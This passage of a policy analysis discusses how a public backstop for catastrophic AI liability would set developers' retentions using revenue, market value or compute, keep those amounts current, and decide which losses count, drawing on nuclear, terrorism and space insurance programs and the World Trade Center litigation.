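| FRONTIER Act | More than 10^26 | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending | In committee |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 | None | In force |

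The American rules mostly require developers to publish safety plans, report incidents and accept audits. None of them sets a retention, and the $500 million revenue threshold is unrelated to the $500 million of insurance at a nuclear site. A threshold only has to classify companies correctly near the line, whereas a retention formula has to give a sensible amount for companies of every size. If Congress attached a retention of 20% of revenue to California's threshold, a developer with $499 million of revenue would have no retention, and one with $501 million would have a retention of about $100 million.

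The EU AI Act comes closer to a formula. It allows fines on providers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage gives the higher figure once turnover exceeds €500 million. The maximum fine is $12 billion for a company with $400 billion of revenue and $300 million for one with $10 billion. But the European Commission can choose any lower fine, whereas a retention has to be a definite sum that a bank or a court can work out in advance.

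### Five tests

A good measure would rise with the danger a developer poses and with its ability to pay. It would also be hard to manipulate, fairly steady from year to year, and easy for a regulator to check. The ratings below are rough judgments, and no measure does well on all five criteria.

| Measure | Tracks danger | Tracks ability to pay | Hard to manipulate | Steady | Easy to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
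| Worldwide revenue | Poor | Fair | Good, if affiliates count | Fair | Good |
| AI revenue only | Fair | Poor for a conglomerate | Poor | Poor | Fair |
| Net assets | Poor | Fair | Fair | Poor | Good |
| Market value | Poor | Fair, until a catastrophe | Good if listed, poor if private | Poor | Good if listed, poor if private |
| AI development spending | Fair | Poor | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| Training compute | Fair | Poor | Fair | Poor | Fair |
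| Effective compute | Fair to good | Poor | Fair | Poor | Poor |
| Tested capability | Good | Poor | Fair | Poor | Poor |

The danger from a model depends on what it can do and how many people and systems use it. Compute is a rough guide to the first and AI revenue to the second. Neither shows how widely people use an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, because the developer may earn nothing from those users and never see them. The EU's criteria are meant to cover both capability and use. According to *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025), they include the number of parameters, the data, benchmark results and the model's autonomy, and they presume market impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to the model.

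Basing the retention on AI revenue would give a conglomerate a lot of freedom in calculating that figure. If a company adds an AI assistant to its office software and raises the subscription from $20 to $25 a month, it could count $5 of that as AI revenue, or all $25, or none. Using total worldwide revenue avoids this problem, provided the law counts the whole corporate group. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* counts any company under common control "directly or indirectly." The FRONTIER Act defines an affiliate only by control through an intermediary, so a literal reading would leave out a subsidiary that the parent owns directly. A court might well correct this, but a statute with billions of dollars at stake should not depend on a court doing so.

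Development spending is a flawed measure because the FRONTIER Act's definition includes money spent on security and evaluation. This does little harm in a $10 billion threshold, but a formula based on that definition would penalize spending on safety. If the retention were 10% of development spending, a developer that spent another $100 million on security would add $10 million to its retention.

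Tested capability is the measure closest to what the law is meant to address. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI asks Congress to require periodic independent assessments of developers above specified capability thresholds. It also wants rules that do not lock today's industry structure into law, which is a fair concern about revenue tests written around the current leaders. OpenAI is one of those leaders and would have an interest in where the thresholds fall. But nobody has a way to convert a test score into a dollar amount. A model that completes 40% of the steps in a dangerous laboratory procedure is not twice as costly as one that completes 20%, and may be no more dangerous if the missing steps are the hard ones. A developer could also lower its score by testing the model without the tools that customers later give it. A regulator could use capability to sort developers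 into two or three tiers, but could not defend a retention that changed with every point of the score.

### Three developers and five rules

This example uses hypothetical numbers to illustrate the differences. Each of the three developers could cause a $30 billion accident.

| Input | Conglomerate | Specialist laboratory | Open-weight firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide revenue last year | $400 billion | $10 billion | $40 million |
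| AI revenue last year | $20 billion | $10 billion | $40 million |
| Market value | $3 trillion | $500 billion | $4 billion |
| Cash it could raise in a crisis | $100 billion | $15 billion | $300 million |
| Effective compute of its largest training run | 4 × 10^27 | 4 × 10^27 | 1 × 10^27 |

Under the compute rule, the retention is $100 million for every 10^26 operations of effective compute. Under the hybrid rule, it is 20% of worldwide revenue, with a minimum of $500 million and a maximum of $20 billion. The percentages in brackets show each retention as a share of the cash the developer could raise.

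| Rule | Conglomerate | Specialist laboratory | Open-weight firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed $500 million | $0.5 billion (0.5%) | $0.5 billion (3%) | $0.5 billion (167%) |
| 20% of worldwide revenue | $80 billion (80%) | $2 billion (13%) | $8 million (3%) |
| 1% of market value | $30 billion (30%) | $5 billion (33%) | $40 million (13%) |
| Charge per unit of effective compute | $4 billion (4%) | $4 billion (27%) | $1 billion (333%) |
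| Hybrid | $20 billion (20%) | $2 billion (13%) | $0.5 billion (167%) |

The fixed sum misfires at both ends. The conglomerate would hardly notice it, and the open-weight firm could not pay it.

A percentage of worldwide revenue is a poor measure for the conglomerate, which would have to bear the first $80 billion of any loss because it also sells advertising and phones. It would pay for the whole $30 billion accident itself, and a backstop would help neither it nor its victims unless losses exceeded $80 billion. That gives it a strong reason to be careful, but also a reason to move its AI business into a separate company. Counting only AI revenue would cut its retention to $4 billion.

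The same rule also underestimates what the open-weight firm can pay, although revenue is supposed to measure exactly that. The firm has $300 million from its investors but would owe only $8 million. Young AI companies often run on investors' money for years, and during that time their revenue is a poor measure of their means.

Market value does surprisingly well in the table, taking about the same share of crisis cash from the conglomerate and the laboratory, because investors price in prospects that the laboratory's revenue doesn't show. But market value can change quickly. At 1% of market value, Anthropic's retention would have been $1.8 billion at its earlier valuation of $183 billion and $15 billion at its November listing, and the first day's trading would have pushed the retention above $20 billion. Congress could reduce these swings by averaging the price over a year or two, but that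 would not help with private companies. Market value is also weak security, since the accident that the retention is meant to cover may wipe it out.

Only the compute rule sets a retention for the open-weight firm that reflects a serious danger. The retention would be $1 billion, more than three times what the firm could raise. After an accident, the higher figure wouldn't increase what victims could collect, which would be $300 million at most under any of the five rules. It would matter before the release if the law required the firm to secure its retention first. The compute rule would then stop the release unless someone richer guaranteed the missing $700 million, whereas the revenue rule would let it go ahead with $8 million in escrow. The timing is especially important with open weights because the firm can't recall the model, and an insurer that later loses confidence can cancel only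 the policy.

Existing laws and proposals classify this firm differently. It is a frontier developer in California and New York, but too small for their heavier duties. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) points out that the Great American AI Act draft requires more than $50 million in revenue even for ordinary frontier developers, so the firm would fall outside it. Under the FRONTIER Act, it could move up to the middle tier if it had earned more than $50 million and spent $1 billion on AI over three years.

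### Compute as a proxy for danger

A developer knows how much compute a training run will use before the model exists, an advantage that no financial measure shares. New York's definition covers anyone who has started or finished training a frontier model, so a regulator could require financial security at the start of the run, when the company may have no revenue and the model has no users. The number of operations in the run also stays the same after release, whereas the developer's revenue may have collapsed by the time a model causes harm three years later.

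A regulator can check the count against physical records. The number of operations is

chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity in use × seconds.

A run on 50,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, at 40% of capacity for 60 days, uses about 1.04 × 10^26 operations, just above the threshold in the American laws. If a developer claimed to have used half as many chips, purchase records and electricity bills would show that the claim was false. The share of capacity in use is harder to check because it is recorded mostly in the developer's own logs. At 35%, the same run would total 0.91 × 10^26, below the threshold. A charge per unit of compute would reduce this problem, since an error of an eighth in the count would change the retention by only an eighth.

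Developers now add much of a model's capability after the first training run. The newer American definitions partly account for this. The RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act both add the computing used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards for good results) to the original total, so a company cannot reduce its total by splitting a run into stages.

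But the wording leaves unclear what happens when one company fine-tunes another's model. If the original operations count toward the second company's total, a two-person start-up that spends a few thousand dollars adapting the open-weight model in the example would take on a $1 billion retention. If they don't, a well-funded company could make a downloaded model far more dangerous and owe almost nothing. A backstop would have to divide the responsibility explicitly, perhaps by counting only the second company's own operations toward its total and leaving the rest with the first.

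The definitions do not mention the computing a model uses while it works. A developer can get better results from the same model by letting it reason for longer or by running many copies together, and the training count stays the same. The count also leaves out what a model gains from other models. A developer can train a small model on a large one's answers, a technique called distillation, and get much of the large model's ability with a fraction of the operations.

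Algorithmic progress weakens raw compute as a measure in the same way. For example, if better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance every year, a model as capable as today's 10^26-operation model would need only 1.25 × 10^25 operations in three years and would fall well below an unchanged threshold. Effective compute is meant to fix this. In Trout's proposal, a government agency estimates an efficiency factor and multiplies the raw count by it. After those three years the factor would be 8, so the smaller run would again count as 10^26 operations.

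However, the agency would have to know the efficiency factor, and the best methods are trade secrets. If the agency credited the whole industry with a factor of 8 while one laboratory had secretly reached 16, that laboratory would owe half of what it should. Its rivals would have the same reason to hide their advances. Efficiency also improves by different amounts for different tasks, so a single factor for coding and biology would be wrong for both. These errors are tolerable in a threshold, but with a charge of $100 million per unit they would change how much developers owe, and developers would litigate them.

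The most serious limit of a flat charge per unit of compute is that the only form of care it would reward is using less compute. According to Trout, the nuclear indemnity fee similarly rewarded only having a smaller reactor. Two laboratories that each used 4 × 10^27 operations would owe $4 billion apiece, even if one had tested its model for six months and the other for six days.

Trout nevertheless recommends basing the fee on effective compute. His version is better than the nuclear one because regular expert surveys would set the rate. If the industry became safer, the rate would fall at the next survey, but it would fall for every developer, including those that had not improved. Suppose five equally large developers pay the same fee, based on their average risk, and one of them halves its own risk. The average falls by 10%, so all five fees fall by 10%, and the developer that reduced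 its risk keeps only a fifth of the saving it produced. Trout also mentions individualized fees, which would return more of the saving to that developer. Experts would have to be able to judge each company separately, and the fees would then depend mainly on their judgments, with compute only a starting estimate.

### Combining the measures

A hybrid can keep the best-behaved part of each rule. The one in the table is

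*R* = min( *C*, max( *F*, *r* × revenue ) ),

where *F* is the $500 million floor, *r* is 20% and *C* is the $20 billion ceiling. The floor applies to developers with revenue below *F*/*r*, or $2.5 billion, and the ceiling to those above *C*/*r*, or $100 billion. Only between those two points does the percentage have any effect. This makes the rates less important than they look. A legislature could argue for months over 15% or 20% and change nothing for the conglomerate or the open-weight firm.

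The floor is still more than the open-weight firm can pay. That may be deliberate, to keep companies with nothing to lose away from frontier models. But a dollar floor also applies to a harmless start-up unless a separate test, such as compute or tested capability, decides who is covered. The American laws already use compute to decide which models are covered and a financial measure to set how heavy the duties are.

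A further step would be to base the price of cover on the measures of danger and the retention on the measures of means. A developer can ignore the part of a retention that it could never pay, but it has to pay a premium every year. Suppose each developer has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing the $30 billion accident. If the laboratory bears the first $2 billion of the loss, a fair premium for the other $28 billion is $28 million a year, or 0.28% of its revenue. The open-weight firm is equally dangerous and would pay almost the same. If it bears the $300 million it really has, its premium for the other $29.7 billion is $29.7 million a year, about three-quarters of its revenue.

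Such a premium might well stop the open-weight release, and supporters of open models could reasonably object. The firm gives its model away, so most of the benefit goes to people who never pay for it. Charging the firm for all the harm without crediting it for the benefit could block releases that are worth having. Congress could subsidize the premium for releases it considered worthwhile. The subsidy would at least show the cost of supporting a release, which a retention of $8 million would hide.

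### Keeping the amount current

Any dollar figure will quickly become outdated in an industry that grows this fast. The table shows a hypothetical laboratory's retention as a share of its revenue under four arrangements, all of which start at $500 million. The laboratory starts with $10 billion of revenue, which triples each year.

| Arrangement | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
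| Revenue | $10 billion | $30 billion | $90 billion |
| Fixed sum | 5% | 1.7% | 0.56% |
| Indexed to inflation of 3% | 5% | 1.7% | 0.59% |
| Scheduled to double every year | 5% | 3.3% | 2.2% |
| 5% of revenue | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The pace is plausible. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion annualizes to $68 billion, so $500 million is already about 0.7% of that annual figure.

Indexing the retention to consumer prices barely helps, because inflation is not what makes the sum small. An index of the industry's total revenue would keep up better, but it would also raise the retention for a developer that had stopped growing. If the industry's revenue grew ninefold while one developer's stayed at $10 billion, that developer's retention would rise from 5% of its revenue to 45%. Indexing each retention to the developer's own revenue avoids this, and is equivalent to setting the retention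 as a fixed percentage of that revenue.

Scheduled increases, like the ones Congress wrote into TRIA, let developers and insurers know the amounts in advance. Congress also doesn't have to vote for a higher figure later, when the companies that would pay it have become richer and better connected. But legislators must guess the industry's growth. If revenue in the example stayed at $10 billion, the amount under the doubling schedule would equal 20% of revenue after two years and 40% after three.

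Lawmakers have so far chosen periodic reviews, which usually have little binding force. SB 53 at first let California's attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer. Legislators removed that power, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), and the state's technology department will instead send them recommendations every year from 2027. Before the law passed, they also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million in response to opponents. New York's new AI office will include recommended updates in its annual reports from 2028. In both states nothing changes until the legislature acts, and the FAA's figure of $3 million per casualty shows that a number can stay in place for a long time despite repeated criticism.

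The FRONTIER Act goes further and lets a Commerce Department official raise the thresholds by regulation, but not lower them, after a review at least every two years that considers algorithmic efficiency, training costs and inflation. If better methods let a small laboratory build a dangerous model with half the compute, the right response might be a lower compute threshold, which the official could not set. Allowing only increases would be less harmful for a retention, but the Act would still be a poor model because a shrinking developer could be left with an amount it could no longer pay.

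The other problem is delay, because a new threshold cannot take effect until 180 days after the final regulation. If a retention followed the same timetable and the official acted at the first two-year review, the new amount would take effect after two and a half years. By then the laboratory's revenue would be about $156 billion, and its $500 million retention would be 0.3% of that revenue.

A retention set as a percentage of revenue adjusts automatically, but its floor and ceiling are fixed dollar amounts that will become outdated. Under the hybrid, the growing laboratory's retention would be $2 billion at first, then $6 billion, then $18 billion. In the third year, with $270 billion of revenue, it would reach the $20 billion ceiling and stop rising with revenue. Congress could index the ceiling to the combined revenue of the covered developers and let a regulator raise or lower it within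 stated limits.

The period over which the law measures revenue also matters. California uses the previous calendar year. The FRONTIER Act adds up 36 months of revenue and checks the total at the start of every month, so one bad quarter or a sale booked a few weeks late makes little difference. But if a company's revenue triples every year, a three-year average is well below its latest annual revenue. The laboratory with $10 billion of revenue had about $3.3 billion the year before and $1.1 billion the year before that, an average of $4.8 billion. A 20% retention would be $2 billion based on the latest year and less than $1 billion based on the average.

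Trout would give the program an expiration date, or build in steps that move more of the risk to private companies as they become able to carry it. An expiration date forces Congress to review the numbers, but it also gives the industry another chance to bargain them down. The law should therefore raise the developers' share if Congress fails to agree on a renewal.

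## Which losses count towards the retention

A formula gives Congress a dollar figure for the retention, but Congress must also decide which losses count towards it. The law could add up losses by claim, by event or by year, and this choice can have a larger effect on a developer's bill than doubling the retention.

Suppose a defect in one widely used model leads to 10,000 claims of $1 million each, or $10 billion in all. The developer's retention is $500 million and, for simplicity, the public layer starts directly above it.

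| How the law counts | Developer pays | Public pays |
|---|---|---|
| Per claim | $10 billion | Nothing |
| Per event, if there is one event | $0.5 billion | $9.5 billion |
| Per event, if there are 10 equal events | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Per event, if there are 30 equal events | $10 billion | Nothing |
| Per year, with all the harm in one year | $0.5 billion | $9.5 billion |
| Per year, with half the harm in each of two years | $1 billion | $9 billion |

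If the retention applies to each claim, the public layer never pays, because every claim is far below $500 million. If it applies to the event and all 10,000 claims belong to one event, the public pays everything above $500 million. But if a court finds 30 equal events, each costs about $333 million and the public again pays nothing. With *n* equal events and a total loss *L*, a developer with retention *R* pays

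min( *L*, *n* × *R* ).

Each additional event costs this developer another $500 million until, at 20 events, it bears the whole loss.

If the retention applies to a developer's total losses for the year, the number of events doesn't matter. However, once the developer has used up the retention, it has no stake in further losses that year. After a $10 billion loss in February, it would pay nothing towards another in June. An annual total could also turn the backstop into ordinary liability insurance for a careless developer. Thirty unrelated accidents of $333 million each would cost the public $9.5 billion, whereas a per-event backstop would pay for none of them. Harm that runs from autumn into spring can also use up two retentions because it falls in two different years.

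### The World Trade Center litigation

The September 11, 2001 attacks led to a multibillion-dollar dispute over how many insured events had occurred. Silverstein Properties had leased the World Trade Center that summer and arranged $3.54 billion of property insurance "per occurrence," in twelve layers. Two hijacked planes hit the towers sixteen minutes apart. Because the loss was far above $3.54 billion, Silverstein argued that the attacks were two occurrences, which would entitle it to up to about $7 billion, while the insurers argued that they were one.

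The appeals judge Walker (2006) explains in *SR International Business Insurance v. World Trade Center Properties, LLC* that only one of the insurers had issued a final policy. The others had signed temporary contracts that left "occurrence" undefined, and the courts had to work out whose standard wording applied to each insurer. The leaseholder's broker had circulated a form that combined all losses "attributable directly or indirectly to one cause or to one series of similar causes," regardless of time or area. The insurer Travelers had its own form, which didn't define "occurrence."

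Nobody seems to have noticed the difference. The broker listed more than 76 discrepancies between the two forms but not this one, according to the 2003 appeals ruling in *World Trade Center Properties v. Hartford Fire Insurance Company* (OpenJurist). The court held that a coordinated attack was one occurrence under the broker's definition, but left a jury to decide whether it was one under the Travelers form.

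Two trials followed. The first took ten weeks, plus more than two weeks of deliberation, according to Simpson Thacher's *Second Circuit Affirms Trial Court in World Trade Center Suit* (2006). The jury found that nine of twelve insurance companies, and all twenty of the Lloyd's syndicates involved, had agreed to the broker's form and so owed for one occurrence. In December 2004, a second jury found two occurrences for nine other insurers. They had provided $1.1 billion of the coverage, according to a news report on the law firm Proskauer's website, so the verdict was worth up to $1.1 billion more to the leaseholder (Pasich, *An Analysis of the World Trade Center 'Two Occurrences' Decision*, 2005). The appeals court upheld both verdicts, which made the same attack one occurrence for most of the insurers and two for the rest.

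The leaseholder could collect at most $4.68 billion, according to JURIST's *World Trade Center insurance settlement reached* (2007). Insurers had paid about $2.55 billion by May 2007, when seven of them agreed to pay another $2 billion and end more than five years of litigation (Los Angeles Times' *WTC insurers to pay $2 billion*). The leaseholder gave up a $500 million claim for interest on late payments. By then, the two sides had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the dispute.

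The broker had written its broad definition to help the policyholder. Walker explains that a policyholder wants a loss below the limit to count as one occurrence, so that it pays only one deductible, but wants a loss above the limit to count as several, so that it can collect the limit more than once.

An AI backstop with a ceiling would create the same conflict. Suppose the public layer pays at most $4 billion per event and the developer, like a launch company, is liable again above that. For the $10 billion loss, the developer would pay $6 billion if a court found one event, $2 billion for two equal events, $1.5 billion for three and $2 billion for four, so its lawyers would argue for three.

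A statute should cause less trouble than the World Trade Center contracts did, because Congress would write one definition for everyone. But Congress would have to write it before an accident, when nobody knows who would benefit from each reading.

### What should count as one event

The nuclear program sets a separate liability limit for each incident, according to ELR's *Atomic Energy Act (including the Price-Anderson Act)*. The terrorism program adds together an insurer's losses from every certified attack in a calendar year before applying its deductible. The space program sets a separate insurance requirement for each launch.

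The closest AI equivalent of a launch is the release of a model. Unlike a launch, which is soon over, a model can stay in use for years while its developer keeps changing it. If one retention covered everything a model ever did, the first catastrophe would use it up, leaving the developer with none of it to lose just when it should be deciding whether to withdraw the model. The developer could also argue about whether an update counted as a new release.

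Calendar years are easier to administer. The U.S. Treasury's *Title I of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002* specifies that a day begins at 12:01 a.m. That precision helps assign a bombing to a year, but it is less useful for a defect that is introduced in training, reaches customers in March and does most of its damage the following winter.

Counting by incident suits AI best, provided the law gives a usable test for when separate harms count as one incident. A reactor accident happens at one site, but a faulty model can harm hospitals in Ohio and banks in Texas months apart, through products that different companies built on it. Trout and colleagues observe that the usual tests of time and physical proximity work poorly for digital harm. They suggest that insurance contracts state what links the losses, for instance by specifying whether losses from similar false outputs count as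 one loss if they all stem from one bad dataset.

The factor must be neither too broad nor too narrow. If the common cause can be the decision to release the model, almost everything the model does wrong is one event and the developer owes one retention. If the cause is the prompt that led to each error, the 10,000 claims are 10,000 events and the backstop never pays. A reasonable middle course would be to group losses from the same technical defect, the same theft of a model or the same method of attack. The law could date the event from the first harm and include all losses over the next three years, so that a new year would not start a new retention.

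If a backstop groups losses by technical cause, someone has to prove the cause of each loss. Trout and colleagues say that without proper logs, it is often impossible to tell whether an error came from the underlying model or from the way a customer set it up. Investigators might have to rerun the prompts on the model alone, then check the customer's own training data and instructions. If a web page misled an AI agent, the page may have changed or disappeared by the time anyone looks. The backstop should therefore require developers and their larger customers to keep the necessary records.

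The definition should also match the exclusions in private policies. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses from failures of the underlying model for now. If the statute defined such a failure more narrowly than the policies did, some losses would have neither private nor public cover.

### Who declares a catastrophe

Leung and colleagues point out that a failure in a shared model, unlike a hurricane, has no external trigger and no obvious scale of severity. They expect a government backstop to need an official certification and a minimum amount of insured losses across the market. But many policies now exclude AI, so the threshold should count everything that developers legally owe to victims, whether or not it was insured.

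CSIS predicts that if the statute leaves the trigger vague, lawsuits over it will consume the program's first decade. CSIS proposes a trigger based on model failure, which may not cover deliberate misuse. If a terrorist uses a model to plan an attack, the developer may say that the model worked as designed, while victims say that its safeguards failed. Congress should specify whether such an attack qualifies.

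The definition should depend on what happened rather than on what someone alleges. The insurer W.R. Berkley has an exclusion for any "actual or alleged use" of AI, which CSIS criticizes because a plaintiff's lawyer could cancel a company's cover just by mentioning AI in a complaint. If a backstop used the same wording, an allegation alone could lead to public payments.

Existing programs keep most of this out of court. No judge can review the Treasury secretary's decision whether to certify an attack as terrorism. The NRC's finding that an accident is an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence," a severe release after which operators must waive most of their defenses, is also final, but the agency must set out its criteria in writing, according to govinfo's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*. An AI backstop would need written criteria even more, since an official with unreviewable discretion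 could refuse to certify an accident to save money, or certify one to rescue a favored company.

### Several developers, or several events

An accident may involve more than one developer, for example if one company trained a model and another modified it. Suppose a court holds one developer responsible for 95% of a $10 billion loss and another for 5%. If each has a $500 million retention for its own share, each pays $500 million. If they instead split a single $500 million retention in proportion to fault, they pay $475 million and $25 million.

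Under separate retentions, the minor contributor would pay only for the damage it caused, so the approach is less harsh on it than it looks. Separate retentions also work when the two companies' retentions differ in size, as they would if set as a percentage of revenue. Both approaches require someone to divide the blame. When harm arises from interactions among many companies' AI agents, there may be no single defect to trace, and Trout and colleagues leave open how insurance contracts should treat such cases.

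Counting losses by event also affects how much money a developer must secure in advance. A developer that has set aside $20 billion for one retention would owe $40 billion after two catastrophes in a year. Congress could limit the total to, say, two retentions a year and require security for both. Otherwise, victims of the first catastrophe may receive all the money set aside, leaving none for victims of the second.

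### Which payments use up the retention

Damages that a court orders the developer to pay should count. Settlements should too, because otherwise the developer would have to take every claim to trial. Both should count only if they arise from a certified event. If an annual retention of $500 million had included ordinary lawsuits, Anthropic's copyright settlement would have used it up, and the public would have covered the company's next loss from the first dollar.

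A developer close to the end of its retention may also settle too generously. If it has already paid $450 million of a $500 million retention and the remaining claims are worth $1 billion, it would pay only another $50 million whether it settled them for $1 billion or $2 billion. The government should have to approve any settlement that would bring the total above the retention, as the FAA must for launch claims.

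It is harder to decide whether legal fees should count. Under the nuclear program, an operator's required protection must pay for investigating and defending claims as well as for damages. Suppose the developer spends an average of $30,000 defending each of the 10,000 claims, or $300 million. If those fees count towards a $500 million retention, victims receive only $200 million from the developer before public money starts. Otherwise, victims receive the full $500 million and the developer spends $800 million in total.

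Counting legal fees towards the retention would make litigation free for a developer whose liability is certain to exceed its retention, since each dollar it spent on lawyers would be a dollar less it had to pay victims. It might well use litigation to hide damaging evidence. Trout and colleagues report that companies already suppress the findings of investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence.

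The better rule excludes the developer's own legal fees from the retention. These fees could be large, because insurers will not always pay them. CSIS reports that a Delaware judge ruled in February that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of claims about social media addiction. Once losses exceed the retention, the developer no longer gains anything by contesting exaggerated claims, so the government should take over the defense or pay only for legal work it has approved. The federal indemnity for nuclear contractors already limits legal costs in this way, according to Counsel Stack's *42 U.S.C. · Chapter 23*.

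Fines and punitive damages should not count either, because punishing the developer would then make the public backstop start paying sooner. The developer's spending on its own product should also be excluded. In the nuclear program, the operator's liability to the public excludes damage to on-site property used to run the plant. If an AI developer could count the cost of retraining a faulty model, it could use up a $500 million retention on a training run it wanted anyway, without paying any victims.

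Emergency measures that protect other people should be treated differently. The nuclear program counts a state's reasonable extra costs of responding to an accident. It also counts the costs of a precautionary evacuation ordered by an authorized state official, even if no accident follows. The AI equivalent might be an official order to shut down a model that hospitals or power companies use.

Suppose a developer has already paid $450 million of its $500 million retention and could prevent another $1 billion of damage by spending $60 million on an emergency shutdown. If the shutdown cost doesn't count towards the retention, the developer saves $10 million by letting the damage happen, because it would pay only the remaining $50 million and the public would pay $950 million. If the cost counts, the developer pays $50 million either way, and the shutdown reduces the public's share from $950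 million to $10 million.
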